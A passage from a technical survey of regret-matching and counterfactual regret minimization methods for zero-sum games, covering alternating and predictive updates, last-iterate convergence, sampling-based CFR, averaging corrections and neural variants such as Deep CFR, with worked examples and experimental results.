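| 2 | 1 | 0.111 | 0 | 1.778 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.251 | 0.491 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.617 | 0.233 |

The row player's regret after four rounds is 1.464 and the column player's is 1.338. Without the improvement term, these would give a gap of about 0.70. The improvements add up to 2.324, which reduces the gap to about 0.119.

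The row player's average, computed from the "after" column, is 0.457, and the column player's is 0.402. The equilibrium probability is 0.4 for both. Using the "before" column for the row player instead would make the gap 0.136.

### Tests of why alternation is faster

In October 2026, Li and Huang compared simultaneous and alternating RM+ on 47 matrix games and several small games with hidden information, using linear averaging throughout. After 20,000 iterations, the gap on the median matrix game was 41 times larger with simultaneous updates than with alternating ones. After 10,000 iterations, it was 119 times larger in Kuhn poker and 321 times larger in Leduc hold'em. Alternating updates had a much smaller advantage in three versions of liar's dice, falling from 8 times in the smallest to about 3 times in the largest.

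They used the equation with the improvement term to split the speedup into two parts. On a logarithmic scale, lower regrets accounted for 60% of the speedup in the median matrix game, and the improvement term accounted for the rest. The theorem of Burch and colleagues therefore explains a substantial part of the speedup, but not why alternation also lowers the regrets.

Li and Huang found evidence against the common explanation that alternation works like a perfect prediction because player 2 sees what player 1 will do next. They tested a version of RM+ in which player 2 also sees player 1's new strategy but uses it only as a temporary prediction, while the stored totals still record regrets against the old strategy. If the explanation were right, this version should perform about as well as alternation, but its gap was 33 times larger on the median matrix game.

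The difference arises because alternation adds the new information to the stored totals, which grow and make later changes smaller. With temporary predictions, player 2's stored totals could remain close to zero, so even a weak prediction could move player 2 from one pure strategy to another. This mostly hurt player 1, whose regret was 23 times larger than under alternation on the median game.

When player 2 stored half of the new information and used the other half as a temporary prediction, the median gap was only 1.7 times that of full alternation. Out-of-date information was much more harmful. When just 1% of player 2's information came from player 1's old strategy, the median gap was 2.6 times larger.

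Standard predictive RM+, in which both players make predictions and update simultaneously, had a gap about 8 times smaller than alternating RM+'s on the median matrix game and 14 times smaller in Kuhn poker. But in Leduc hold'em, alternating RM+ beat every predictive method in the comparison. Combining alternation and prediction usually helped on the matrix games, where the median improvement over simultaneous RM+ was about 42 times for alternation, 260 times for prediction and 8,300 times for both.

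These experiments reject particular versions of the prediction explanation, and they cover only fairly small games. Results for fictitious play also suggest that prediction and alternation have distinct effects. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Lazarsfeld and colleagues that fictitious play with prediction has constant regret in two-action zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium in which both players mix. With alternation instead of prediction, regret can grow like √T even in matching pennies.

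Alternation provably speeds up convergence for some other learning rules. *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (2026) recounts a 2022 result by Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras that the gap of the averages falls at least as fast as T^(−2/3) under alternating Hedge. For alternating RM+, Li and Huang measured a typical decline of about T^(−0.82) between 20,000 and 200,000 iterations, but it is still unknown whether alternating RM+ has a guaranteed rate of 1/T.

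## Changes to the rule that make the current strategy converge

Weighting and alternation help the average strategies approach equilibrium sooner, but under RM+ the current pair of strategies may still circle it. One problem is that a single new regret can move a strategy from one extreme to the other when the stored totals are small. Another is that the rule does nothing to move a circling pair closer to equilibrium.

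One way to create an inward pull is to look ahead. Each player takes a tentative step, works out which actions would do well against the opponent's tentative strategy, then returns to the starting point and uses those results to take the real step. When the strategies move in a circle, an ordinary step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. The direction of motion at the tentative point is turned slightly towards the centre, so a short enough real step in that direction ends inside.

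### Smoothing, lookahead steps and restarts

Cai and colleagues study two variants of RM+ that Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both use smoothing to keep a player's totals from all becoming small. After every update, the program replaces the totals with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to at least 1. For example, totals of 0.01 and 0 become 0.505 and 0.495, so a further regret of 0.01 hardly changes the strategy.

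Let P stand for this replacement, Q for a player's totals and r for the instantaneous regrets. Extragradient RM+ makes two updates per iteration:

Q_tentative = P[Q + η r(current strategies)]

Q_new = P[Q + η r(tentative strategies)]

Smooth predictive RM+ halves the work by using the previous iteration's regrets for the tentative step. Both rules need a step size η because the minimum sum is fixed at 1. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 would make the regrets 100 times larger relative to that minimum, so unlike RM+, both rules depend on the units of payoff.

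In every matrix game, the current strategies of both rules converge to a single equilibrium if η is small enough. For extragradient RM+, the proof treats the two players' totals as one point z and an equilibrium pair as another point z\*. If L limits how fast the regrets can change, then

‖z_new − z\*‖² ≤ ‖z − z\*‖² − (1 − η²L²) ‖z_tentative − z‖²

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. The distance to z\* never grows, and every tentative step uses some of it up, so the squared lengths of all the tentative steps have a finite sum. Among the first T steps, at least one must have a length of at most a constant divided by √T. The gap is at most a constant times that length, so the smallest gap so far shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

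This leaves open the possibility that the strategies drift forever among several equilibria. Cai and colleagues rule this out by showing that the strategies can repeatedly approach at most two points. Because the steps shrink to zero, the strategies could not keep moving between two separate points without also repeatedly approaching others in between, which would make more than two, so there is only one such point.

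The constants are large. In the earlier game with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1, the bound on the smallest gap is about 61.6/√T when play starts from uniform strategies. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 therefore takes about 38 million iterations, compared with 720,000 for the average strategies of RM.

Restarts improve the rate. Whenever the tentative step becomes shorter than a threshold, the program rescales each player's totals to add up to 1, halves the threshold and continues. The current gap then converges linearly, meaning a bound on it shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. The proof uses the fact that in any matrix game, the gap is at least some constant c times the distance to the nearest equilibrium. The program doesn't need the value of c, but the rate depends on it. In the same small game, the theorem's bound halves only about every 394,000 iterations.

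Actual runs converged much faster. On the 3 × 3 game where RM+'s gap stayed around 0.1, both smoothed rules reached the limits of machine precision after about 1,000 iterations, even without restarts. Cai and colleagues chose the best of five step sizes for each rule. On the 25 random games, the smoothed rules far outperformed every other variant of RM+ except alternating predictive RM+, which did better than they did. That variant needs no step size, but it has no convergence proof.

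These theorems do not cover CFR, where each information set would have its own smoothed totals and its own values, and those values would depend on play elsewhere in the tree. Cai and colleagues leave that case open.

### Penalties that change the game

Another way to pull the strategies inward is to penalize each player for moving away from a fixed reference strategy. The penalty, subtracted from the player's payoff, is τ times the relative entropy between the player's strategy and the reference. Relative entropy measures how much two strategies differ and is zero only when they are equal.

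The altered game has a different equilibrium. In the circling game with uniform reference strategies and τ = 1, the players' equilibrium probabilities for their first actions are about 0.489 and 0.391, instead of 0.4 and 0.4. These strategies have a gap of about 0.195 in the original game. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.409 and 0.393 and the gap is 0.032, but the inward pull is also weaker.

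A program can reach the original equilibrium by gradually reducing τ, or by keeping τ fixed and moving the reference. If the solution for τ = 1 becomes the new reference, the equilibrium of the next altered game is about 0.432 and 0.354, which is closer to 0.4 and 0.4. A reference that no longer moves must be an equilibrium of the original game, because there the penalty gives neither player a reason to switch.

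Perolat and colleagues (2021) used a moving reference with follow-the-regularized-leader, and Liu and colleagues (2023) used penalties with mirror descent and with CFR. Li and Huang report that these methods converge linearly to the equilibrium of the altered game. For the original game, they report that Perolat and colleagues prove convergence but give no rate, and that Liu and colleagues prove a rate slower than linear. These results cover game trees as well as matrix games, but users must also choose the strength of the penalty.

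#### Optimistic mirror descent on game trees

Optimistic mirror descent also uses a penalty, but the penalty limits only how far a strategy moves in one step and leaves the game unchanged. Lee and colleagues apply the method to a player's entire list of realization weights, whereas CFR reduces regret separately at each information set.

The player keeps a base point and chooses each strategy by taking a step from it, using the last payoffs as a prediction of the next ones. After seeing the new payoffs, they use them to move the base point. Lee and colleagues consider squared distance and entropy as penalties, each in a plain and a "dilated" form. The dilated form applies the penalty to the action probabilities at each information set and multiplies it by the player's own reach, which lets the program compute the step one information set at a time, starting at the end of the tree.

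In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, the last iterate of all four versions converges. With dilated entropy, convergence is linear if the equilibrium is unique, a condition Kuhn poker doesn't meet because it has many equilibria. Lee and colleagues use earlier work by Wei and colleagues to show that mirror descent with the plain squared-distance penalty converges linearly in game trees without requiring uniqueness, but each step is harder to compute.

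These guarantees for game trees are stronger than those of any regret matching rule, but the methods that provide them have a step size to tune. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which solvers based on regret matching were much faster than optimistic mirror descent, despite weaker worst-case rates.

### Keeping the regret vector from getting shorter

Smoothing sets a fixed minimum for the totals, so its effect depends on the scale of the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues instead base the minimum on the totals' past size. The length of a player's regret vector is the square root of the sum of the squared stored totals. Under plain RM+, this length never falls, because each new list of regrets is at right angles to the totals. Under predictive RM+, it can fall, because the player acts on a prediction that is not included in the totals.

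Suppose a player has stored totals of 1 and 1, the last strategy was uniform, and the last action values were 2 and 0. The predicted regrets are 1 and −1, so predictive RM+ plays only the first action. If the prediction is correct, the new regrets are 0 and −2, and the stored totals become 1 and 0. The length of the vector of totals has fallen from 1.41 to 1. The player has done well, but new regrets can now change their next strategy more easily, which makes the opponent's predictions worse.

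Increasing-regret predictive RM+ (IR-PRM+) removes this effect in three steps:

1. The player adds the predicted values m(a) to the stored totals Q(a), then subtracts the same number γ from every entry. They choose γ so that the positive part of the result, P(a) = Q(a) + m(a) − γ, has the same length as Q.
2. They play in proportion to [P(a)]⁺.
3. When the real values v(a) arrive, they calculate the prediction errors e(a) = v(a) − m(a) and store [P(a) + e(a) − Σ_b σ(b) e(b)]⁺ as the new totals.

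In the example, adding the predicted values gives 3 and 1. With γ = 1.59, P is 1.41 and −0.59, so the player again chooses only the first action. The prediction is correct, so there are no errors to add. The stored totals become 1.41 and 0, and the length is still 1.41.

The update has the same effect as feeding the prediction to RM+ in infinitely many tiny pieces and then feeding it the error in one piece. Each tiny piece is at right angles to the current regret vector, so it turns the vector without lengthening it. The error is also at right angles to the vector and can only lengthen it. If a player's regrets start at zero, changing the units of payoff scales all these quantities equally and leaves the strategies the same. There is no step size to choose, but finding γ makes each iteration slower than in predictive RM+.

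#### From bounded movement to a rate of 1/T

Let dᵗ be the distance between the strategy given by the stored totals and the strategy the player actually uses after the prediction. Let Nᵗ be the length of the totals, n the number of actions, and gᵗ(a) the prediction error after subtracting its average under the player's strategy. Zhang and colleagues prove that

R(T) ≤ √(Σₜ Σ_a gᵗ(a)²) − (1/2n) Σₜ Nᵗ (dᵗ)²

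The first term is the usual bound, with prediction errors in place of regrets. The second comes from treating the prediction as arriving in tiny pieces. The usual analysis overstates the player's regret because it assumes they used each intermediate strategy as the pieces arrived. They used the final strategy throughout, and it did better against the predicted values.

The next step needs lookahead. In IREG-PRM+, the version that uses it, each player predicts the action values against the strategy given by the opponent's stored totals. The prediction error is then at most a constant times the opponent's distance dᵗ. Let D be the sum of (dᵗ)² over both players and all iterations. Since the lengths never fall, Nᵗ has a positive minimum once a player's totals are no longer all zero. Adding the two bounds gives

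R₁(T) + R₂(T) ≤ C√(1 + D) − bD

for some positive constants C and b that depend on the game. If D were very large, the right-hand side would be negative. But the sum of the regrets in a zero-sum game is never negative, so D must stay below a constant, however long the run is.

The total squared prediction error is therefore bounded too, and so is each player's regret. Dividing the regrets by T shows that the gap of the plain average strategies shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. At least one of the first T iterations must also have squared movements of at most a constant divided by T. A player with much to gain from switching would have moved further in response to the prediction, so the gap at that iteration is at most a constant divided by √T.

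Without the reset of negative totals, the rule still has constant regret, but the proof that individual iterations converge no longer holds. A prediction may not change the probability of an action with a large negative total, so a small movement no longer implies a small gap.

#### The version for CFR

In a game tree, a separate copy of the rule runs at each information set. The two-player argument needed a sum of regrets that cannot be negative. The players' total regret against an equilibrium is such a sum. The formula for regret against a fixed strategy expresses it in terms of the regrets at each information set, weighted by the player's own reach under the equilibrium.

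If every weight is positive, the same algebra bounds the movement at every information set, which is why the theorem requires an equilibrium that can reach all of them. The theorem guarantees that the smallest gap among the current strategies shrinks like 1/√T, in addition to the 1/T rate for the average strategies. If every player makes only one decision, after receiving some private information, the condition holds because each player's own reach is always 1.

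Convergence in tests was faster than these theorems guarantee. Zhang and colleagues ran several rules on the 3 × 3 matrix game and on small versions of liar's dice, Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and Battleship. With IR-PRM+ at every information set, the gap of the current strategies appeared to converge linearly to zero in every game, whether the program used lookahead, simultaneous updates with the last values as predictions, or alternating updates. Alternating predictive CFR+ behaved the same way, but discounted CFR did not. No rule was fastest in every game. No theorem yet explains the linear convergence in game trees.

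Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive form of optimistic gradient descent that reduces its step size as prediction errors accumulate. It performed about as well as IR-PRM+ in most of the games. This suggests that regret matching algorithms perform well largely because of how they set their step sizes, a method that ordinary gradient methods can copy.

### How the step size settles

The length of the regret vector acts like an inverse step size. When RM+ cycles steadily, the length keeps growing, but Li and Huang prove that with IREG-PRM+ it levels off in every matrix game. The squared length grows in each iteration by at most the squared prediction error, and the sum of these squared errors is bounded.

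The step size therefore approaches a positive limit. Since the movements also go to zero, every point that the run keeps approaching is an equilibrium. To show that there is only one such point, Li and Huang adapt an argument by Nguyen and colleagues. For any equilibrium, they weight the totals in each player's regret vector by that equilibrium's probabilities and add them up. This sum never falls and is bounded above, so it converges. For regret vectors of given lengths, it is largest when they point in the same directions as the equilibrium strategies. If the run repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one equilibrium, the sum for that equilibrium converges to its maximum, so the whole run converges to that equilibrium.

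#### The condition for linear convergence

Suppose the equilibrium is unique and each player mixes. Near it, the rule stops using all other actions, and the update becomes almost linear. Let B be the payoff matrix for the actions used at equilibrium, with the value of the game subtracted from every entry. A singular value σ of B measures how much the matrix stretches in one direction. If c₁ and c₂ are the sums of the players' final totals, the limiting step size is η = 1/√(c₁c₂). The part of the error that belongs to σ is then multiplied in each iteration by about

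√(1 − q + q²), where q = η²σ²

This factor is below 1 exactly when ησ is below 1. If this holds for the largest singular value, convergence is linear, and its overall rate is that of the part of the error that shrinks most slowly.

In the game with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1, subtracting the value of 1/5 gives a matrix with entries 1.8, −1.2, −1.2 and 0.8, whose only non-zero singular value is 2.6. The table shows what would happen if both players' totals levelled off at different sums.

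| Sum of each player's final totals | ησ | Factor per iteration | Effect on a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.47 | grows |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.896 | halves in about 6 iterations |
| 50 | 0.052 | 0.9987 | halves in about 513 iterations |

The factor is never below √3/2, or about 0.866. Convergence is therefore slow when the totals level off too high, and when they are too low, nearby strategies move away from the equilibrium. In the second case, the growing errors lengthen the regret vectors, which reduces the step size. Li and Huang expect this to continue until the condition holds, but they have not proved it.

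They tested it on 216 random matrix games with 5, 20 or 50 actions per player. They could measure the limit in 184 of them, and ησ for the largest singular value was always below 1, with a median of 0.790 and a maximum of 0.9985. The other 32 runs reached a gap of exactly zero. They could fit a rate to the measured gaps in 155 games, and the median ratio of predicted to measured rate in those games was 1.000.

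The condition can fail in carefully built games. In one family of 3 × 3 games, a run from zero totals treats the second and third actions identically. With exact arithmetic, the run converges to an equilibrium at which ησ can be far above 1. In one of these games, ησ would be 1.46 with exact arithmetic, but rounding errors broke the symmetry after 23 iterations, and the run then settled at a step size for which ησ was 0.75.

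The theory also provides a way to monitor progress with little computation. Near the limit, the growth in squared length per iteration is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so if the growth falls by a factor of 100, the gap has fallen by a factor of about 10. In game trees, where measuring the gap requires computing a best response, Li and Huang tracked a similar quantity, the total squared size of the corrections at all information sets. On a logarithmic scale, its correlation with the gap was 0.998 in Kuhn poker and 0.997 in Leduc hold'em. These results are only empirical, since the theorem covers matrix games and not game trees.

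#### One evaluation per iteration

Lookahead doubles the work, because the program must calculate the action values twice per iteration. The version that Sullins and Kash studied avoids this by using the last observed values as predictions, and they showed that its current strategies converge to the set of equilibria. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, November 2026) gives explicit convergence rates for this version in matrix games.

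The regret vectors again level off in every game. Near an equilibrium where every unused action is strictly worse, convergence is linear if the limiting step size is below a threshold that depends on the order of updates.

| Prediction | Updates | ησ must be below | Smallest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | Simultaneous | 1 | 0.866 |
| Last values | Simultaneous | 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 | 0.707 |
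| Last values | Alternating | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.707 |

Reusing old predictions requires smaller steps than computing new ones, but at the best step size it reduces the error more per iteration, with half as many evaluations. For small steps, the logarithm of the error falls about twice as fast when the players update in turn as when they update simultaneously.

Li and Huang compared the formulas with runs on 240 random games. In all 163 games with a suitable unique mixed equilibrium, ησ ended below the threshold for the update order used. In 16 alternating runs, it settled between 0.577 and 0.667, where simultaneous updates should be unstable. When they restarted play from limits in this range, the strategies moved away under simultaneous updates and converged under alternating ones. The order of updates can therefore determine whether the current strategy converges, although here the simultaneous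 runs that start from zero settle at a smaller step size.

Convergence was modestly slower without tuning. The step size the rule settled on gave a median of 72% of the logarithmic convergence rate of optimistic gradient descent with a hand-tuned step size.

### Half-sized predictions with alternating updates

For solvers that update the players in turn, Nguyen and colleagues found a simpler fix that doesn't require calculating γ. Half-prediction RM+ stores its totals as RM+ does, but adds half of each action's latest regret when choosing the next strategy. If the stored totals are 2, 1 and 4 and the latest regrets are −1, 1 and 3, it plays the three actions in proportion to 1.5, 1.5 and 5.5.

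With alternating updates in any matrix game, the gap of the algorithm's average strategies shrinks like 1/T, the smallest gap among its current strategies so far shrinks like 1/√T, and the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium. This convergence depends on alternation, because Nguyen and colleagues built a matrix game in which the current strategies fail to converge with simultaneous updates. They prove the same three results for alternating IR-PRM+ with the last values as predictions.

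Their proofs use alternating regret, which measures both the old and the new strategy against the same action values. It equals twice the ordinary regret minus the player's total improvement from updating. The two players' alternating regrets sum to 2T times the gap of the average strategies, with an error no larger than the payoff range. A constant bound on both alternating regrets therefore gives the 1/T rate, without the separate improvement term that appears when using ordinary regret.

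The table shows half-prediction RM+ on the game with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1. Both players start with uniform strategies, and in each round the column player responds to the row player's new strategy. The equilibrium probability is 0.4 for both players.

| Round | Row player's probability of first action | Column player's probability of first action | Gap of current pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
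| 2 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 2.769 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.371 | 0.851 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.188 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.121 |
| 15 | 0.400 | 0.391 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.007 |

The regret vector can still get shorter. For example, the length of the column player's vector falls from 2.783 to 2.780 between its third and fourth stored updates. Nguyen and colleagues control this by subtracting half the squared length of the latest change from the squared length of the vector. The corrected number never falls, and in this case it rises from 6.06 to 7.18. Convergence therefore doesn't require that the regret vector never get shorter, although that condition is sufficient.

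They also show that one half is the only fixed multiplier that satisfies their bound on alternating regret for every bounded sequence of action values. With a larger multiplier, an adversary can make the totals shrink while the strategies keep cycling. With a smaller one, alternating regret can grow like √T even when the values change very little. Other multipliers may still work in self-play, where the values come from another learner rather than an adversary. Full predictions with alternating updates work very well in practice, for example in Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess (chess with a partly hidden board) better than any human.

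The evidence for game trees is experimental. Nguyen and colleagues ran the CFR version with alternating updates on 15 games. In most comparisons, it reached the target exploitability levels sooner than alternating predictive CFR+, whether measured in iterations or running time. It also beat the version with IR-PRM+ on most of the games.

### Training against a best response

CFR-BR, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2012, keeps regret matching and changes the opponent instead. One player runs CFR, while the other plays a best response to the first player's current strategy in every iteration. The convergence guarantee covers only the player who runs CFR, so solving for both players takes two runs.

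Suppose player 1 runs CFR, and let eᵗ be the amount by which player 1's strategy at iteration t falls short of the game value v against a best response. Player 2 plays that best response, so player 1 earns exactly v − eᵗ. An equilibrium strategy would have earned at least v every time, whatever player 2 did. Player 1's regret is therefore at least the sum of the shortfalls:

Σₜ eᵗ ≤ R₁(T)

In ordinary self-play, a player can have low regret even when some of its individual strategies are bad, because the opponent may fail to exploit them. A best responder exploits every weakness immediately, so every weakness adds to the regret.

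If average regret is at most ε, so is the average shortfall. At most a fraction p of the iterations can then have a shortfall above ε/p, since a larger fraction would push the average above ε. A program that stops at an iteration drawn at random from the first T therefore returns a current strategy within ε/p of the game value with probability at least 1 − p. This is the high-probability guarantee for CFR-BR's current strategy, and it holds in game trees with perfect recall as well as in matrix games.

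After 1.28 million iterations in Kuhn poker, player 1's average regret is at most 0.01, and at least 90% of the current strategies up to then are within 0.1 chips per hand of the game value. Getting at least 90% of them within 0.01 takes 100 times as many iterations, or 128 million, whereas the average strategy is within 0.01 after the first 1.28 million.

The last strategy is not guaranteed to be good, and the current strategy may keep changing. But training already computes how much each strategy earns against a best response, so the program can save the best strategy so far, whose shortfall is at most ε. The main drawback is that computing the best response normally requires a pass through the full game tree in every iteration.

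## How large solvers store, approximate or skip the average

In many games, even one full pass through the tree takes too long, so a solver has to work from samples. It may also lack the memory for a second table to hold the average strategy's numerators. Some solvers correct the average for the sampling, some train a neural network to imitate it, and some skip it and play the current strategy.

### Monte Carlo CFR

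Monte Carlo CFR visits only part of the game tree in each iteration. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) introduced it as a family of methods that differ in how they choose the sample. The program divides the payoff at each sampled end position by the probability of sampling that position, so a payoff with a one-in-ten chance of being sampled counts ten times as much. On average, the sampled regrets therefore equal the regrets that CFR would calculate.

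External sampling updates one player at a time. It explores every action at that player's decisions but draws a single action at the opponent's decisions and at chance events. Outcome sampling plays one game from start to finish and updates only the information sets along the way. The player being updated must sometimes choose at random so that every relevant end position can be reached. In the 2009 tests, choosing uniformly at random 60% of the time worked well.

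The savings per iteration are very large, as these average times show:

| Game | Full CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker with 500 cards | 28 s | 0.099 ms | 0.046 ms |
| Goofspiel with 7 cards | 110 s | 150 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 38 s | 70 ms | 0.062 ms |
| Princess and Monster (pursuit) | 120 s | 28 ms | 0.085 ms |

Sampling makes the regrets noisy, so the program needs more iterations. With probability at least 1 − p, the regret under external sampling is at most 1 + √(2/p) times CFR's bound. For p = 0.05 this factor is about 7.3, so the same guarantee takes about 54 times as many iterations. In Goofspiel, each iteration was more than 700 times faster than in CFR, so external sampling reaches the guarantee sooner even in this worst-case calculation. The bound for outcome sampling is larger by a further factor of 1/δ, where δ is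 the smallest probability of sampling any relevant end position.

Lanctot and colleagues compared the methods by the number of positions they visited. In Goofspiel, both kinds of sampling brought the gap below 0.5 within a few million visits, while full CFR needed 2.5 billion. Sampling helped least in latent tic-tac-toe, where a move stays hidden until after the opponent's next move, and outcome sampling did worse there than full CFR. Full CFR can skip branches that the opponent never enters, and in this game its first iteration visited 142 million positions but some later ones visited only 5 million.

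### Correcting the numerators

The average strategy needs its own correction, because a program can add to a numerator only when it visits the information set. In the earlier example, player 1 checks a Queen with probability 0.9 in one iteration and always calls a bet afterwards, then checks with probability 0.1 in another iteration and never calls. The correct average calls with probability 0.9.

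Suppose the program samples games from the current strategies and, on each visit to a decision, adds the current strategy multiplied by the player's own reach, as full CFR does. Own reach then counts twice, because it also affects how often the program visits the decision. If player 2 bets equally often in both iterations, the expected weights of the two iterations are in the ratio 0.81 to 0.01, and the average strategy calls with probability about 0.988.

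External sampling offers a simple way around this. The program updates a player's numerators while exploring for the opponent. During that pass it draws the player's actions from the current strategy and tries all of the opponent's actions, so the expected number of visits to an information set is proportional to the player's own reach. (Chance also affects the number of visits, but equally in every iteration.) The program can then add the current probabilities without weighting them. In the Queen example, nine tenths of the visits come from the iteration that always calls.

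With outcome sampling there are three common corrections:

| Correction | Amount added on a visit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastically weighted | Own reach × current strategy ÷ probability of sampling the position | Right on average, but noisy |
| Optimistic | Own reach × current strategy × iterations since the last visit | Wrong if own reach has changed since then |
| Lazy | Own reach summed over all iterations since the last visit × current strategy | None, after a final pass through the tree |

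The first method divides each addition to the numerators by the probability of sampling the position, as the program does with the regrets. If the player's own reach is 0.5 and the program samples the position one time in a thousand, it adds 500 times the current strategy on each visit and nothing otherwise. The total is right on average, but a few rare visits can dominate it for a long time.

Optimistic averaging avoids the large multipliers by assuming that the player's own reach in the iterations since the last visit to an information set was the same as it is now. The current strategy at an unvisited information set doesn't change, because its regrets don't change, but own reach may change with the player's strategy earlier in the tree. If own reach was 0 in the nine iterations since the last visit and is 1 now, the program adds 10 times the current strategy when it should have added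 it once.

Lazy averaging fixes this by passing the weight down the tree. Each information set keeps a store of own reach that the program has not yet used. On a visit, the program multiplies the store by the current probability of each action, adds the results to the numerators and to the stores of the possible next information sets, then empties the store. This loses no information, but the program must update all of these next sets, including those outside the sample, and in poker there can be many after a new card. At the end of the run, some weight remains in the stores, and only a pass through the whole tree would move all of it to the right numerators.

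Rounding can also spoil a long average. Li and Huang note in *GPU-CFR* that with linear weights, the numerators grow in proportion to T², while each new contribution grows only in proportion to T. In single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, a new contribution is about as small as the rounding error after some 17 million iterations, and additions may eventually stop having any effect. Li and Huang therefore store the numerators in double precision, even when the rest of the calculation uses single precision. Full CFR rarely runs that long, but sampled runs can, and the largest poker run of 2007 did.

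### Training a network to imitate the average

Sampling saves time but not memory, since a table still needs an entry for every action. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019) introduced Deep CFR, which replaces both tables with neural networks. In each iteration, Deep CFR explores a small part of the tree by external sampling and stores the sampled regrets in a large memory. It then trains a value network to predict the regrets of all actions from the player's cards and the betting so far. Regret matching applied to these predictions gives the current strategy, even at information sets the program has never visited.

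The value network represents only the latest regrets, so Deep CFR needs a second memory to compute the average strategy. While the program explores for one player, it saves the other player's current action probabilities at every information set it passes. As described above, this automatically weights the entries by the other player's own reach. Each entry also gets a weight equal to its iteration number.

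At the end of the run, the program trains a second network to predict these saved probabilities with the smallest possible squared error. The mean of a list of numbers is the single prediction that minimizes squared error, so a perfectly trained network would return the weighted average strategy. If nine of ten equally weighted entries for the Queen give a calling probability of 1 and the other gives 0, the best prediction is 0.9.

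When the memory is full, the program discards entries in a way that gives those from all iterations the same chance of surviving. When Brown and colleagues instead kept only the most recent entries, exploitability began to rise once the memory had filled up, even if it was large enough to hold entries from many iterations.

Approximation also weakens the theoretical guarantee. The bound on Deep CFR's average regret includes a term that depends on the value networks' error and does not shrink with more iterations. The network that approximates the average strategy adds further error, which the bound does not include.

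Brown and colleagues tested Deep CFR on flop hold'em, a two-player poker game with two betting rounds and more than a billion information sets. Each network had only 98,948 parameters. Deep CFR's final strategies had a gap of 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about as good as a table-based solution that grouped the game's decisions into 3.6 million clusters. Neural Fictitious Self-Play, an earlier method that combines networks with fictitious play, had a gap of 47 thousandths.

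In limit hold'em, which has four betting rounds, the programs could be compared only in matches. Deep CFR beat Neural Fictitious Self-Play by 43 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the same units, it beat a table-based strategy with 3.3 million groups of decisions by 6, lost to one with 33 million groups by 6, and lost to one with 330 million groups by 11. These results show that the method can compete with hand-designed groupings, but they don't show how much of its remaining weakness comes from the second network.

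### Keeping the old networks instead

Single Deep CFR, which Steinberger introduced in 2019, removes the second network. It saves the value network from every iteration and draws one at random before each game, which is equivalent to playing the average. If the average has linear weights, it must draw the network from iteration t with probability proportional to t.

At four bytes per parameter, a network of the size used in flop hold'em takes about 0.4 MB, so storing both players' networks from 450 iterations would take about 356 MB. A table for the same game would need several gigabytes for a single iteration. In Steinberger's experiments, Single Deep CFR had lower exploitability than Deep CFR and beat it in one-on-one poker. These results are consistent with Deep CFR's second network adding error, though both methods still have the errors of the value networks.

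Brown and colleagues note that a program may still play well if it stores only some of the old networks. But the proof no longer applies exactly, because it needs the average of all iterations, and regularly spaced copies can give a misleading sample. In the earlier matching pennies example, the players cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails, and their full average is the equilibrium. A program that saved every fourth iteration would save the same pair of actions each time, so its average would have the largest possible gap. Saving randomly chosen iterations avoids this particular problem.

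### Neural CFR in 2025 and 2026

More recent neural solvers learn the regrets differently but still train a network for the average. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that can learn only by playing sample games and cannot go back to try other actions. The researchers wanted to use the faster variants of CFR, which discount old regrets and reset negative totals. Deep CFR can't easily do either because it fits a network to one large collection of old and new samples.

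The program can train each network from the one before it. In every iteration, it takes the old network's predictions, sets the negative ones to zero, discounts the rest and adds the newly sampled regrets. The new network learns to predict the result. The program can then discard the regret samples, but it must still store strategies from the whole run because the final network has to imitate all of them.

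Xu and colleagues also simplify the correction for sampling. Dividing by small sampling probabilities produces a few huge values that make a network hard to train, so they save the plain current strategy during the opponent's updates. This would give the right weights with external sampling, but with outcome sampling the opponent follows only one action at each decision, so the weight also includes the probability that the opponent's sampling leads to that decision. Xu and colleagues describe this as a form of weighted averaging.

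The extra weight can differ between information sets, so the usual proof, which requires a single weight for each iteration, does not cover it. In the Queen example, suppose player 2 bets after a check only with the King in the first iteration and with both possible cards in the second, and sampling replaces player 2's choice with a random one 60% of the time. The saved strategies then average to a calling probability of about 0.87, not 0.9. The distortion is small here, and the noise this method avoids may well be worse.

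The results were good. On eight small games, the two new algorithms usually converged faster than earlier methods that learn from sampled games. In flop hold'em, the researchers played 20,000 matches against five simple programs with different styles:

| Algorithm | Average winnings in chips |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR with outcome sampling | −7.8 ± 1.4 |
| DREAM | −2.0 ± 3.1 |
| New algorithm without prediction | 11.6 ± 1.2 |
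| New algorithm with prediction | 11.3 ± 0.9 |

Winnings against five fixed opponents are weaker evidence than exploitability, because none of those opponents searches for the program's worst mistake. The tests also changed several things at once and did not compare the final network with stored value networks, so they do not show which way of representing the average is better.

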